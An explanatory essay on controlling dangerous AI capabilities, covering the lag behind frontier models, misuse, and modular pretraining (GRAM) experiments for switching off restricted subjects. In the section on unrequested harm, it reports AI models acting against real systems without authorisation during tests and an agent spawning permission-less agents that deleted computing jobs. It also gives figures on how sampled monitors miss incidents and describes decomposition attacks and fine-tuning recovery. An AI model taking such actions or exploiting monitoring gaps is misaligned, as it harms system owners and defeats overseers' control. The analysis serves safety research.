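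A short lag is therefore a reason to give vetted defenders the restricted version quickly, even at some risk of a leak. It also weakens the case for keeping broad blocks on the public version for long, since attackers may soon be able to download an equivalent model. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning, because its rule for vulnerability searches already depends on what other models can find. Closed labs also have some influence over the lag, because distilling their models can shorten it.

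Attackers may not need a Mythos-class model. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one distillation case, they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Weaker models may have been good enough for attackers, but the safeguards on Fable may also have deterred them, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Mythos-class models were also available for only part of that period. Attackers can also spread a decomposition attack over several permitted models, so that no one developer receives the whole task.

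### Harm that no user requested

A developer can't learn from vetting or a misuse classifier whether a model will stay within its task. The problem is greatest in the developer's own testing and internal work, where the users are trusted employees or testers who often turn the classifiers off to measure the model's full ability.

Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 involved such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration error had left an outside test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In both cases, the testers had switched off the model's cyber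 safeguards.

According to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs (about 8%) a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also without its cyber classifiers, took the other two. The 8% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because it comes from a single challenge with safeguards off. Fable's classifiers might have interrupted some of these actions, since they also screen what the model does during a task.

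Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered whether there were others.

Internal use has a similar problem. Automated monitors check the agents run by Anthropic's employees afterwards, but they read only a sample of some kinds of traffic. The cyber incidents behind the new risk assessment all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, it has about an 18% chance of seeing any part of a 100-exchange incident. In another case, an employee's agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions and thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that.

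Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cyber incidents. The company raised it as a precaution and thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

Anthropic also has an internal model, "Model 2", that belongs to neither version. According to thezvi, the company describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not intend to release it. The safety of such a model depends on how secure the weights are and how well the company supervises its own staff and agents. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra, which checks whether the model is exceeding its authority, is closer to the kind of control needed here than vetting or a misuse classifier.

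### Ways to leave a capability out

A developer can try to make a public model that is bad at a dangerous subject, so that a jailbreak would expose little dangerous capability. Toh and Jain propose something like this for the lowest of their three access tiers, where capability would be "bounded by design rather than by a policy applied afterwards." However, they have small teaching models in mind, not a rival to Fable.

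Developers can remove a capability in several ways. Data filtering removes texts on a restricted subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it further to do badly at the subject. With model branching, a developer trains one model on filtered data and then teaches separate copies the restricted subjects. Filtering is the most thorough method if the developer can identify the relevant texts, but every combination of subjects needs its own expensive training run.

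In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic, which also provided computing support for the scaling experiments.

### How modular pretraining works

Language models normally consist of many layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in each layer and adds a much smaller module for each restricted subject. Training then goes as follows:

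1. The developer sorts the training texts into a general set and one set for each restricted subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the core always runs and learns. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
3. When the model trains on, say, virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the rest of the shared network learn from it only with a set probability.
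4. After training, the developer switches modules on or off for each group of users.

In symbols, the output of a layer is

*h*(out) = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible combinations. A public version could have all four off, while a vetted virologist could get the virology module alone.

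The probability in the third step determines how often the shared network learns from restricted texts. If the network learns from them more often, the model becomes better at the subject when the module is on, but switching the module off removes less of that ability. The researchers set the probability to 0.5 in the main experiment.

### What the experiments found

Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had learned about a subject by how well it predicted new text on that subject, and expressed the result as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects the user is allowed to access and 0 for the rest.

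They first trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million artificial children's stories. With GRAM, the model scored 0.95 on the restricted topics that were switched on, almost the same as the 0.96 from separately filtered models. On one topic that was switched off, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, unlearning and two forms of branching, one of which adds small adapters to a shared model. They then tried to restore the missing subjects by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens, roughly an eightieth of a subject's original training text.

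| Method | Training compute for five combinations (one ordinary run = 1) | Separate full models to run | Removal compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 | 5 | The reference |
| Branching with full copies | 1 | 5 | Similar |
| Branching with small adapters | 1 | 1 | Similar |
| Unlearning | 1 | 5 | Fine-tuning mostly reversed it |
| GRAM | 1 | 1 | Similar |

The adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one subject was on, but usually got worse when the researchers combined several. GRAM's advantage was larger when half of the training texts lacked labels. It scored 0.60 on the switched-off subjects, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Those two methods treated unlabelled virology as general text. This matters because no developer can label a web-scale collection perfectly. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also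 absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, but they haven't confirmed this.

They also trained models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only virology switched on. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and all three methods removed the other subjects more completely as the models grew. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was also an outlier, which they attribute to their training settings.

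### What nobody has shown at frontier scale

A model of 5 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether the results hold for frontier models or in a real product. They also don't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. Frontier models go through a lot of this training.

Their measure also has limits. Predicting text about virology is related to, but not the same as, being able to help with a virus, and a score of 0.60 is far from zero. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while the core was trained on a large collection of ordinary computer code. Much of the skill of writing an exploit may be general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a coding assistant. The researchers accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous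 capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. The Mythos models successfully predicted the assembly of a viral shell without explicit training for it, which suggests that biology may have the same problem.

The fine-tuning test represents an attacker with few resources. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data or computing power would recover some of the missing capability, even from filtered models. This matters most for stolen or published weights, because users of a hosted model often can't retrain it freely. But those users may be able to give the model papers to read, and a strong general model could learn some of the filtered-out material from them. Tests of frontier models should measure how much they can learn this way.

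### Whether both controls would still have to hold

If removal worked completely, the public version would lack the dangerous capability that the restricted version has, so the first premise of the argument that both controls must hold would be false. Jailbreaking the public version would not give an attacker that capability. With the invented numbers used earlier, the attacker's chance of getting it would fall from 14.5% to 5%, all from the restricted version. Unlike a fallback, removal would work even on requests that the classifiers miss.

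Vetting would still have to hold, because the restricted version would have the capability switched on. With GRAM, the switch would have to work too. All the modules belong to one system, so a wrong setting could give the public a module meant for vetted users, much as one setting left Anthropic's contractors without biology classifiers for eleven months. Training a separate public model would avoid that mistake but cost more. If removal was only partial, as the experiments so far suggest, the developer would still want classifiers on the public version. An attacker would then have to get past the classifiers and also supply the knowledge the model lacks.

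Removal doesn't protect against a thief who steals all the weights, including the modules. It could help with open-weight models if their developers deleted the dangerous modules before publishing, as Roland and colleagues suggest, but a rival has no obligation to do so. It could also make internal agents safer, because most jobs don't need every module and a developer could leave the others off.

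Honest users might not prefer a model with its virology module switched off to one with classifiers, which can let through a patient's question and still block advanced virology. Switching off the module makes the model worse at every virology question, including a student's. The model might also answer badly without any notice that something was missing, which is close to what users objected to in June. A developer would therefore need to tell users which subjects it had removed.
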